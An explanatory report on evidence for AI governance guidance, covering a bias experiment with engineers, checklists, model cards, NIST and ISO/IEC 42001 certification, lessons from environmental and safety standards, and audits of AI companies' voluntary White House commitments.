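Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. Most participants were on a machine-learning bootcamp at a research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Of the bootcamp participants, 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

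Chance decided what each engineer received.

| Group | Training data | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and paper | Biased | The same reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample |

The biased data over-represented people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, so a program trained on that data would tend to underrate women. The paper explained standard ways to correct such data. One common method gives more weight to people the sample has too few of. If the data contains 100 women from a group that should have 300, the engineer counts each woman three times.

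Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of the benefit came from engineers with better data working longer and responding more to the rewards for accuracy, which the researchers also varied at random. Managers usually decide whether to pay for better data, so guidance addressed to engineers may not reach the people who can do the most about bias.

The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions rather than bias, which is error that leans consistently one way. Suppose a woman's real score is 260, and three engineers' programs predict 230, 250 and 270. The average prediction is 250, 10 points too low. Three engineers who have read the reminder take more care, and their programs predict 245, 250 and 255. The average squared error, the usual measure of error, falls by about two-thirds, but the average prediction is still 10 points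 too low.

An employer that checked only accuracy would think the reminder had solved the problem. This mistake is realistic because people who build AI confuse fair models with accurate ones, as *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports. The interview study recommends training that explains the difference.

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and the group given the paper produced worse programs overall than the group given only the reminder. The comparison between the two groups is reliable because engineers were assigned to them at random. The evidence that understanding the paper helped is weaker, because the engineers who understood it may simply have been better engineers.

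It is unclear why the paper made things worse. Engineers who ignored it should have done about as well as those with only the reminder. Some may have tried the correction and got it wrong, for example by giving the under-represented women less weight instead of more. Others may have spent time on the paper instead of their program. In their registered plan for the trial, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the researchers warned that programmers might misunderstand the guidance, ignore it or apply it incorrectly. They did not register the plan until 17 days after the first round began. It also called for 200 freelancers, but fewer than a third of that number took part, so the results rest mainly on the bootcamp.

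The experiment made it easy for guidance to work in one way, because the researchers scored every program on a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the bias properly would get a better grade or a bigger prize. But companies often test hiring tools against their own past decisions. If those decisions favoured men, correcting the bias can make a tool look less accurate, which gives the engineer a reason not to correct it.

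In another way the experiment made the task harder, because the engineers had only a document to learn from. A company could also train its staff in the method and have a colleague check the code. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a technical guide alone, but it provides little evidence about teaching engineers to use one.

### When more detail helps

Practitioners often ask for more detail. More than 100 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that guidance and tools for responsible AI were too abstract for real design and development work. One of those papers surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe in 2024. Their organisations struggled to apply large technology companies' published guidelines, mostly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues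 (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Eleven complained of a lack of AI-specific standards, and eight of a lack of tools for assessing AI. But 13 also described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, and people in a rush may not read a longer guide.

Long guidance can also leave out what a team needs. Deng and colleagues found that most tools evaluate a model's outputs and offer much less help to the people who choose or label the data. A fairness toolkit will calculate the hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.70, but it will not show whether the employer should stop marking down career breaks. Needs also differ between products: lenders have to work with legal definitions of discrimination, while people who build chatbots worry that long conversations may become manipulative. Most of the 161 papers call for more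 specific guidance without offering any, and only 19 proposed something designed for a particular product, sector or stage of the work.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed much of the psychological research on specific and vague instructions, which spans decades, and found that people with a specific, demanding goal usually do better than people told to do their best. The advantage can disappear or reverse when the task is complex and people have not yet learned how to do it, which fits what happened to the engineers with the technical paper. The research also suggests that telling analysts to calculate an impact ratio every month will work better than telling them to remove bias from the training data, because a competent analyst already knows how to divide one rate by another.

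Detail can also make enforcement less consistent. The sociologist John Braithwaite and the psychologist Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States in the 1990s. Australia had 31 broad standards, such as providing a homelike environment, while the United States had over 500 much more precise rules. Australian inspectors agreed with one another more often than American ones did, contrary to the usual assumption that precise rules produce consistent verdicts. No inspector can keep 500 rules in mind, so American inspectors tended to look for the violations they were used to finding. Australian inspectors could consider every standard at every home and discuss the evidence with colleagues, staff and residents.

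The two countries' inspection systems differed in other ways, and consistent verdicts do not prove that residents received better care. The finding also gives little support to voluntary AI principles. Broad standards worked in Australia because trained inspectors visited homes and argued about what the standards meant, and companies that publish AI principles seldom have anyone in that role. The finding is still a reason to doubt that adding items to AI guidance will improve it.

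### Surgical checklists

A short checklist avoids some of these problems because it covers steps that people already know how to take. The best-known test comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization list at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams went through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity, for example, and counted the sponges. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

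Hospitals around the world adopted the list. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards and found almost no change.

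| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Who recorded use of the list | Trained data collectors and surgical teams recorded six of the safety steps | Hospitals reported how often they used the list |

The fall in Ontario's death rate was not statistically significant, but that does not show the checklist was useless. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with a fall of almost half, which would have been obvious across more than 200,000 operations.

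One explanation for the gap is that Ontario's surgical teams did not really use the list. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. The main doubt about those figures is in the headline of The Hospitalist's article on an editorial about the study, written by the Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape: *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At the eight hospitals, which had a trained data collector and the support of management, teams carried out all six of the safety steps the researchers measured for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Ontario's hospitals counted only whether a team had gone through the list at all, which is easier to achieve.

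Results from a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory offer some support for this explanation. Its staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed it, but did not fall for those whose teams completed part or none of it. However, teams are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient arrives close to death, and Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the difference.

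The way hospitals introduced the checklist may matter more than the checklist itself. At each of the eight hospitals, a local investigator led the project, received information about where that hospital was falling short, and adapted the checklist to its routine. The lead researchers visited every site. Staff at three hospitals also had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room, where delays were less common, instead of on the ward. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83% across the eight sites. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special programme or training to introduce the checklist, but the province did not require formal team training.

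The original study may also have overestimated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not affect the results, but staff at every site knew about the project. At one hospital in a rich country, teams had already been carrying out all six measured steps for 94% of patients, and that share did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Extra compliance with those six steps cannot explain the fall, though the new team briefings may have helped, or it may have been partly luck. Across the four hospitals in rich countries, which resemble Ontario's more closely, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but that change was not statistically significant.

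Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Haugen and colleagues then published a trial that randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using it. Complications fell from about 20% to about 12%. The checklist therefore probably helps when hospitals introduce it carefully, although its effect on deaths is less certain.

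Ontario's experience is more relevant to AI governance, because a government or head office that wants every team to use a checklist will usually ask for completion rates. If a company reports a fairness checklist for 99% of its launches, that figure, like an Ontario hospital's, shows that someone filled in the form but gives little idea of whether anyone ran the tests.

### Fairness checklists

Many questions about fairness have no agreed answer, so a fairness checklist cannot work as a simple memory aid, like one that reminds a surgical team to count sponges. Madaio and colleagues developed a fairness checklist in 2020 with practitioners from 12 technology companies, and modelled it partly on those used in structural engineering. Engineers use them to make sure that the right people have met and discussed a building's risks. There is little research on whether the engineering checklists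 work, partly because buildings take a long time to finish.

The practitioners wanted the list to fit how they already worked. Many earlier AI checklists grouped their questions by principle, such as fairness or privacy. Madaio and colleagues arranged theirs by the six stages of a project, from imagining a system to maintaining it after launch, and looked for moments when teams already paused. Practitioners still expected trouble with some items. For example, their companies tracked revenue and speed after a launch but had no process for tracking fairness.

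Practitioners also worried about numerical items. One said that a list with a target "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". The hiring employer, for example, could game a target by passing fewer men. The researchers therefore left out thresholds and asked teams to define their own fairness criteria and to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms.

Without a threshold, a team can work through every item on the checklist honestly and still launch an unfair product. If a system fails the team's own criteria after launch, under the checklist the team should revise it, or document why it can't and consider shutting it down. A threshold is easier to cheat, but it gives a junior tester something definite to cite. A sensible company might use both a number that stops a launch and a required discussion of how the team reached that number.

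In 2024 Madaio and colleagues studied what happens when practitioners adapt the same checklist to their own projects. They interviewed 13 people from seven organisations for about an hour each. Only three had already used the checklist, so most answers describe what people thought they would do.

The participants expected adapting the checklist to take substantial work. A health team would have to add rules on patient privacy, and others wanted to skip stages or regroup the items. Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant liked a question about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" The same participant suggested adding the items to the company's existing privacy review, because staff were tired of reviews. This would save time, but fairness could easily become a minor part of a process designed for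 privacy.

Participants generally thought that product or project managers should adapt the list, but many didn't know who would decide whether a team had completed an item properly. One said, "we don't have a clear owner of this". In surgery, the nurse who reads out the list can see whether the sponges were counted, but a manager who receives a ticked box about stakeholder harms may have no way to tell how long the team thought about them.

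Participants did see a benefit in adapting the list together. One, who advised clients on AI projects, thought a checklist mattered more for the awareness it creates in the people planning a project than for the finished document. That benefit depends on people taking the questions seriously, and seven interviewees in *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024) said practitioners often have no incentive to do so. One said that getting someone to engage critically with their own design takes "more than just asking them a specific question".

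Companies use checklists and detailed instructions more than they did. Deng and colleagues note that in 2020 practitioners rarely had fairness checklists in their daily work, whereas recent studies describe data scientists and product managers adapting them to existing tools. In another study in the review, practitioners said a Google guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. The evidence for these changes in routine is people's own accounts. No researcher appears to have randomly assigned a fairness checklist to some product teams and compared what they launched with what other teams launched. A large company could run that experiment fairly easily.

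### Conference checklists and model cards

Checklists about documentation are easier to study because outsiders can see the result. In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist on reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers could repeat the work. It covered, for example, whether authors described their data and reported how many times they ran an experiment. That year about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half in 2018.

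This is a large change, but the checklist does not explain all of it. The organisers began formally encouraging authors to submit code in the same year, and sharing code was already becoming more common. Authors also had an unusually strong incentive, because they were competing for places at the conference and reviewers could see their answers. A product team filling in an internal form has no such audience. Publishing code is also a simple action that authors already know how to take, like confirming a patient's name.

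A model card is a short document describing an AI model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and Deng and colleagues report that more practitioners now use it. In the largest count, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards in 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 44% of the models they examined had a card, and those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Popular models are therefore much more likely to have a card, though this may be because established developers write more documentation and attract more users.

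Developers filled in the cards' training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. This is roughly what we would expect if people complete the parts that are easy or useful to them. A developer already has the training settings, and users need some of them to run the model. Testing for limitations takes extra work, and reporting them may put users off. The counts predate most of the models now on the site, so the current figures could be better or worse.

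Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads then rose moderately. Many developers still leave out the awkward sections, although they would have a commercial reason to write good cards if this result holds more generally.

Templates can also spread omissions from one project to the next. The 2024 study of fairness checklists describes a team that adapted a form for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted form lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the new data. The omission was unintentional, and the team could have completed every remaining field correctly. A buyer can see a blank section in a public model card but cannot tell when someone has removed a section from the template.

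## Whether frameworks and certified standards improve firms

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to list every control in the standard's annex and justify leaving any out. An outside auditor reads that list, and so could notice that a team had removed a section from its template. Firms that follow the NIST framework do much of the same work, but with no auditor checking it.

### What a firm does under the NIST framework

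NIST divides the four functions into 72 outcomes, each a sentence describing something the organisation should have in place. Under Govern, which supports the other three functions, the hiring employer would make an inventory of its AI systems, train staff, decide how much risk it will accept and plan for what to do if a supplier's model fails. The inventory would list the CV software and the person responsible for it.

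Under Map, the employer writes down what the software is for, what it can't do and whom it could hurt. Measure includes testing the software for accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and involving people who did not build it. Under Manage, the employer first decides whether to use the software. It then reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each remaining risk, and makes sure somebody can switch the software off.

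An organisation can work on some outcomes and leave others for later. NIST suggests writing one profile of current practice and another of intended practice, then using the difference as a work plan. Firms don't have to show either profile to outsiders, so a firm that has only read the summary can make the same claim to use the framework as one that has done all this work.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is still current. NIST notes that the White House's instruction to revise it also covers its references to misinformation and climate change. In March, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks.

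### How a firm gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The firm first chooses which activities and systems its AI management system will cover. Senior managers then approve a policy, and staff assess the risks, including each AI system's effects on individuals and society. The standard's annex offers 38 controls, such as those for data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns. In a Statement of Applicability, the firm records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest. After the management system has run for a while, the firm audits itself, managers review the results, and staff correct what went wrong.

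The outside auditor then usually reads the documents, and later interviews staff and samples records to check whether the firm does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

The software company Auditdata (2026) has published its certificate, which shows how specific the scope can be. It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work, according to a Statement of Applicability dated 12 March 2026. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, the decision came a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by April 2027. The certificate also carries a warning that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

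That warning follows from what an auditor checks. A hiring vendor that finds an impact ratio of 0.70 and records why it accepts the risk can pass. A competitor that has never tested its tool should fail, even if the tool's ratio happens to be 0.95. The certificate is evidence that a firm would probably know about a problem, so a buyer checking whether the tool is fair still has to ask for the test results.

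Buyers should also check which services a certificate covers. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service, so it gave Rekognition customers no assurance about that service. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

Firms received the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO set AI-specific requirements for the bodies that issue them. ISO (2025) published those requirements as ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, adding to the general standard for certification bodies. Recent certificates may therefore rest on more competent audits than the earliest ones.

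### How many firms have certificates

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from the international association of accreditation bodies, describes the first edition of the survey to include ISO/IEC 42001. The survey counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates from accredited bodies at the end of 2025, across all the standards it covers. These included 1,611,729 for ISO 9001 (quality management), 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (workplace safety).

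In these totals, about 330,000 certificates fall outside the three largest standards. ISO/IEC 42001 can account for only some of them, because the rest of the standards include long-established ones for information security and food safety. The number of certificates would also be a poor measure of how much AI they cover, since one certificate can cover a whole company or four of its services.

Surveys of readiness are weaker evidence still. In July 2026 the audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that 74% of enterprises say they are audit-ready for AI and "Only 27% Actually Are". Schellman sells audits and certifies firms against ISO/IEC 42001, so it profits when companies worry about failing an audit. It also did not assess the companies. CIO Dive reported that both figures came from the same 525 American professionals involved in governance. Nearly three-quarters thought their organisation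 could pass an AI compliance audit, and 27% described its programme as fully mature. These answers can both be right, because an organisation does not need a fully mature programme to pass an audit.

### The European standard

EN 18286, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. Its method resembles that of ISO/IEC 42001, but it is designed to match Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, including most hiring software, to run such a system.

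CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that this status creates a legal presumption of conformity. If the hiring vendor follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching part of the Act unless they can show otherwise. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption.

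EN 18286 changes rather little for now, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "this standard changes everything". It covers the provider's management system, and the provider must separately meet the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the other standards for high-risk systems are still in development. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

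Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing the delayed standards as one reason. Firms had asked for more detail so that they could comply, and the postponement gave them more time before they had to.

Harmonised standards also give private bodies a large part in deciding what the law means in practice, which resembles what Edelman described. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies draft the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

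### Separating the standard from the firms that choose it

No published study appears to have compared changes in firms' AI systems after they adopted the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 with changes at similar firms that did not. Both are new, and nobody collects comparable data on how firms' AI systems perform. But researchers have for decades studied similar programmes for pollution, quality and workplace safety, and most of their effort has gone into separating the effects of joining a programme from existing differences between the firms that join and those that do not.

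Suppose certified hiring vendors have an average impact ratio of 0.86 and uncertified ones 0.74. Two years later the averages are 0.90 and 0.78. The certified vendors are still 0.12 ahead, but both groups gained 0.04, so certification seems to have added nothing. Comparing gains removes any advantage the certified vendors had from the start.

Comparing how much adopters and non-adopters improve can still mislead, because a firm that starts at 0.74 has more room to improve than one that starts at 0.86. Researchers therefore often match each adopter with a non-adopter that started at a similar level, but matching accounts only for differences they can observe. If a new chief executive decides to clean up the company and gets it certified as part of the effort, the company will improve with or without the certificate. To address this, some researchers look for an outside push that makes firms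 more likely to get certified but has no other effect on their performance, such as a large customer that demands certificates from all its suppliers.

### Environmental, quality and safety standards

ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for a management system but does not limit the harm itself. A certified factory must have a plan for its emissions, but the standard does not cap them. In work published in 2005, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash used data on more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. They modelled which facilities would get certified and controlled for each one's record on emissions and compliance. Certified facilities cut their emissions faster than uncertified ones and spent less time in breach of the Clean Air Act.

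This is probably the best evidence in favour of certifiable standards. But all these facilities were already subject to the Clean Air Act's inspections and legal limits, and had to report toxic emissions publicly. The study shows that a management standard can add to the effect of a working law, which may not apply to an AI firm in a country without one. The result also depends on the model of which facilities join, which can account only for differences the researchers thought to include.

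David Levine and Michael Toffel studied ISO 9001 in 2010 using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business than their matched counterparts. Those that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay, and their injury rates fell slightly. These results are evidence against the common fear that documenting every procedure makes work worse for employees. The study did not measure whether products improved. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a company could win sales through the certificate without changing its products. Companies that expect to grow also have more reason to get certified.

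In a 2024 study of OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel used injury records from thousands of American workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the standard's effect. But certified workplaces then improved further, with about a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses than they would otherwise have had. A buyer could therefore treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace for both reasons, while a government deciding whether to promote the standard should count only the improvement.

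### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, did worse. The American chemical manufacturers' association made its members adopt this set of codes after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. For years the programme had no outside auditors and, in practice, no penalty for members who ignored it.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members' factories with others in the industry between 1987 and 1996, judging each against the pollution expected for its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members and tended to pollute more to begin with. This is the reverse of the usual selection effect, and it makes sense if firms with bad reputations gain most from joining.

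In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined Responsible Care with a longer run of data. They used an outside influence on membership to account for firms choosing whether to join. Plants whose owners belonged to the programme emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In a companion study, however, they found that the programme cut accidents by more than half.

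The two results fit together if firms use a management programme mainly to reduce harms that cost them money. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Applied to AI, this suggests that a voluntary framework will do more to prevent outages, data leaks and embarrassing chatbots than to help the women whom a hiring tool turns away, because they never learn why they got no interview and the vendor loses nothing.

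| Programme | Did outsiders check? | How researchers dealt with selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 (Potoski and Prakash) | Yes, auditors | Modelled who would join and controlled for past record | Emissions fell faster |
| ISO 9001 (Levine and Toffel) | Yes, auditors | Matched adopters with similar companies | More survival and growth, slightly fewer injuries |
| OHSAS 18001 (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Yes, auditors | Compared changes at certified and similar workplaces | About a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses |
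| Responsible Care (King and Lenox) | Not at first | Compared changes, allowing for size and industry | Members improved more slowly |
| Responsible Care (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) | Not at first | Used an outside influence on membership | More pollution, fewer accidents |

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides's 2008 meta-analysis of voluntary environmental programmes, with data on more than 30,000 firms, gives only partial support to the idea, which the table might suggest, that outside audits make the difference. Overall, firms that stayed out improved by about 8% more than firms that joined. The gap was about 24% for programmes in which members monitored themselves. Certification seems to have prevented the worst results, but the analysis did not show that members of certified programmes improved more than non-members. It pooled few studies of rather different programmes, some with weak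 controls for selection, so it should not outweigh a careful study such as Potoski and Prakash's, but it is a good reason not to expect much from a programme that nobody checks.

### Who pays the auditor

Even an outside check depends on the auditor's incentives. Firms choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so an auditor that fails too many clients may lose business.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much auditors' terms matter in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants had to hire private auditors. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles. When independent engineers took the readings again, they found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund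 and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so selection cannot explain the result. The plants were under a legal duty, and corruption may be worse there than among firms that certify AI companies, which accreditation bodies also oversee. But ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have a harder task, because a judgement that a firm assessed its risks adequately is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, which anyone with the right instrument can repeat. A certification scheme could try assigning auditors or paying them centrally at low cost.

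### When firms follow through

Jodi Short and Toffel asked in 2010 which firms keep a promise to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through, as were those that had committed under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to make the threat go away.

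So inspection helps, but a firm that is threatened individually may respond with only a promise. The finding about poor compliers is the most awkward for AI frameworks, because it means they do least for the firms that most need to change. It also bears on the view that voluntary guidance and law are rivals. In Short and Toffel's data, self-regulation worked best where regulators were already active, as they were at the plants that Potoski and Prakash studied.

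### Australia changes the format twice

Australia has advised its firms on the same subject in several formats within six years, so it should be a good place to see whether format matters.

In 2019 the Australian government published its eight AI Ethics Principles. Pant and colleagues found that the principles raised awareness among people who build AI. In September 2024 the government added the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which had ten guardrails. The first guardrail was to set up an accountability process with an owner, a strategy and training, which is more specific than a general call for accountability. Others covered risk management, testing, human control, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the ten guardrails with shorter guidance built around six practices, in a brief version for beginners and a longer one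 for specialists.

The research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed about 400 executives for the centre's Responsible AI Index in 2024, and 78% believed that their organisation was using AI safely and responsibly. The researchers compared those beliefs with the specific practices that the executives reported, and judged that only 29% were right. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices on the list. This method is better than Schellman's because it checks a general opinion against particular actions, though the same people supplied both.

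The index came out on the same day as the guardrails, so it describes firms after five years of principles and before any of the newer guidance. It suggests that the principles had left most of the work undone. Later editions cannot easily show what the guardrails achieved, because every Australian firm received them at once, leaving no comparison group. If the government had introduced them in one state or industry first, researchers would know much more about their effects.

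The prospect of regulation changed along with the format. When the Australian government published the voluntary guardrails, it also proposed making nearly identical ones compulsory for high-risk uses. Nine of the ten were the same, and the tenth would have required firms to demonstrate compliance through a formal assessment. Firms in late 2024 could therefore treat the voluntary version as preparation for a law. In December 2025 the government dropped that approach in its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws. If firms had adopted the guardrails mainly because they expected a legal duty, their interest should have faded after that, but it should have continued if they found the guardrails useful. Nobody seems to have tested this, although such a test would be more informative about voluntary guidance than another survey of how many firms have a policy.

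### Legal defences for following a framework

Some American states have tried to encourage firms to use voluntary frameworks by making conformity a legal defence. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies the idea to AI. It prohibits firms from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. A firm that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework.

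Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, requiring firms to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for their risk programmes, and a firm that found and fixed a violation while following one of them would have a defence. The act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until June while its opponents pressed for a narrower replacement. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the act for criticism and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Because the act's terms have been in dispute from the beginning, it provides almost no evidence of how firms respond to such a defence.

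There is a good case for these defences. They reward firms for looking for their own violations, an incentive that the company avoiding "public calamities" lacked. They also give small firms a rough idea of what will count as enough. The risk, as in Edelman's account of employment law, is that courts will accept paperwork as proof of care. Much depends on how judges read "substantially complies". A firm could produce a full set of NIST documents that nobody acts on, and because the framework has no thresholds, a court has little to judge those documents against.

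The Texas defence also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. The risks it lists include harmful bias and false information, which are close to the subjects the White House told NIST to remove from the main framework. If NIST edits the profile in the same way, a Texas firm could do less about both risks and keep its defence, without the state's legislators having voted on the change.

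Whether a defence changes conduct depends on the liability it removes, and in Texas that liability is small. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, a firm has 60 days after receiving notice to fix a violation, and the penalty for one it cannot fix is between $80,000 and $200,000. If a vendor thinks it has a 5% chance each year of one $200,000 penalty, the defence is worth at most $10,000 a year to it, enough for a few weeks of one employee's time. The employer with the impact ratio of 0.70 has even less reason to want the defence, because under the act a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate.

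## Whether AI developers keep commitments that no one enforces

The penalties in the Texas act are small, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have also made promises to governments that carry no penalty. Outsiders have checked some of these promises in detail, and a few have since become law, so they are a good test of voluntary guidance.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments at the Biden administration's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

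In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies that made the commitments. The commitments do not say what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They used three for the promise to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it): whether a company secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

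Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Scores also varied a lot between commitments.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias | 55% |
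| Share information about risks with each other and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities, including with outside experts | 35% |
| Use AI on problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper's summary gives a figure of 17% for model weights, with 11 companies at zero, but its table of scores gives 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table but zero in the summary.

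A zero may just mean that a company published too little, as with the company disclosures that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO examined. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights closely but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them on a shared server. Companies also have a better reason to stay silent about security than about most subjects, because a detailed description could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more. The security promise also made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

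Some of the high scores also mean little. Half the companies automatically got their points for marking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Every company also reported what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway.

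Even a deserved high score does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. The study has no scores from before July 2023, and some of the practices are older than the commitments. OpenAI published a report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Such a selection effect could also explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest.

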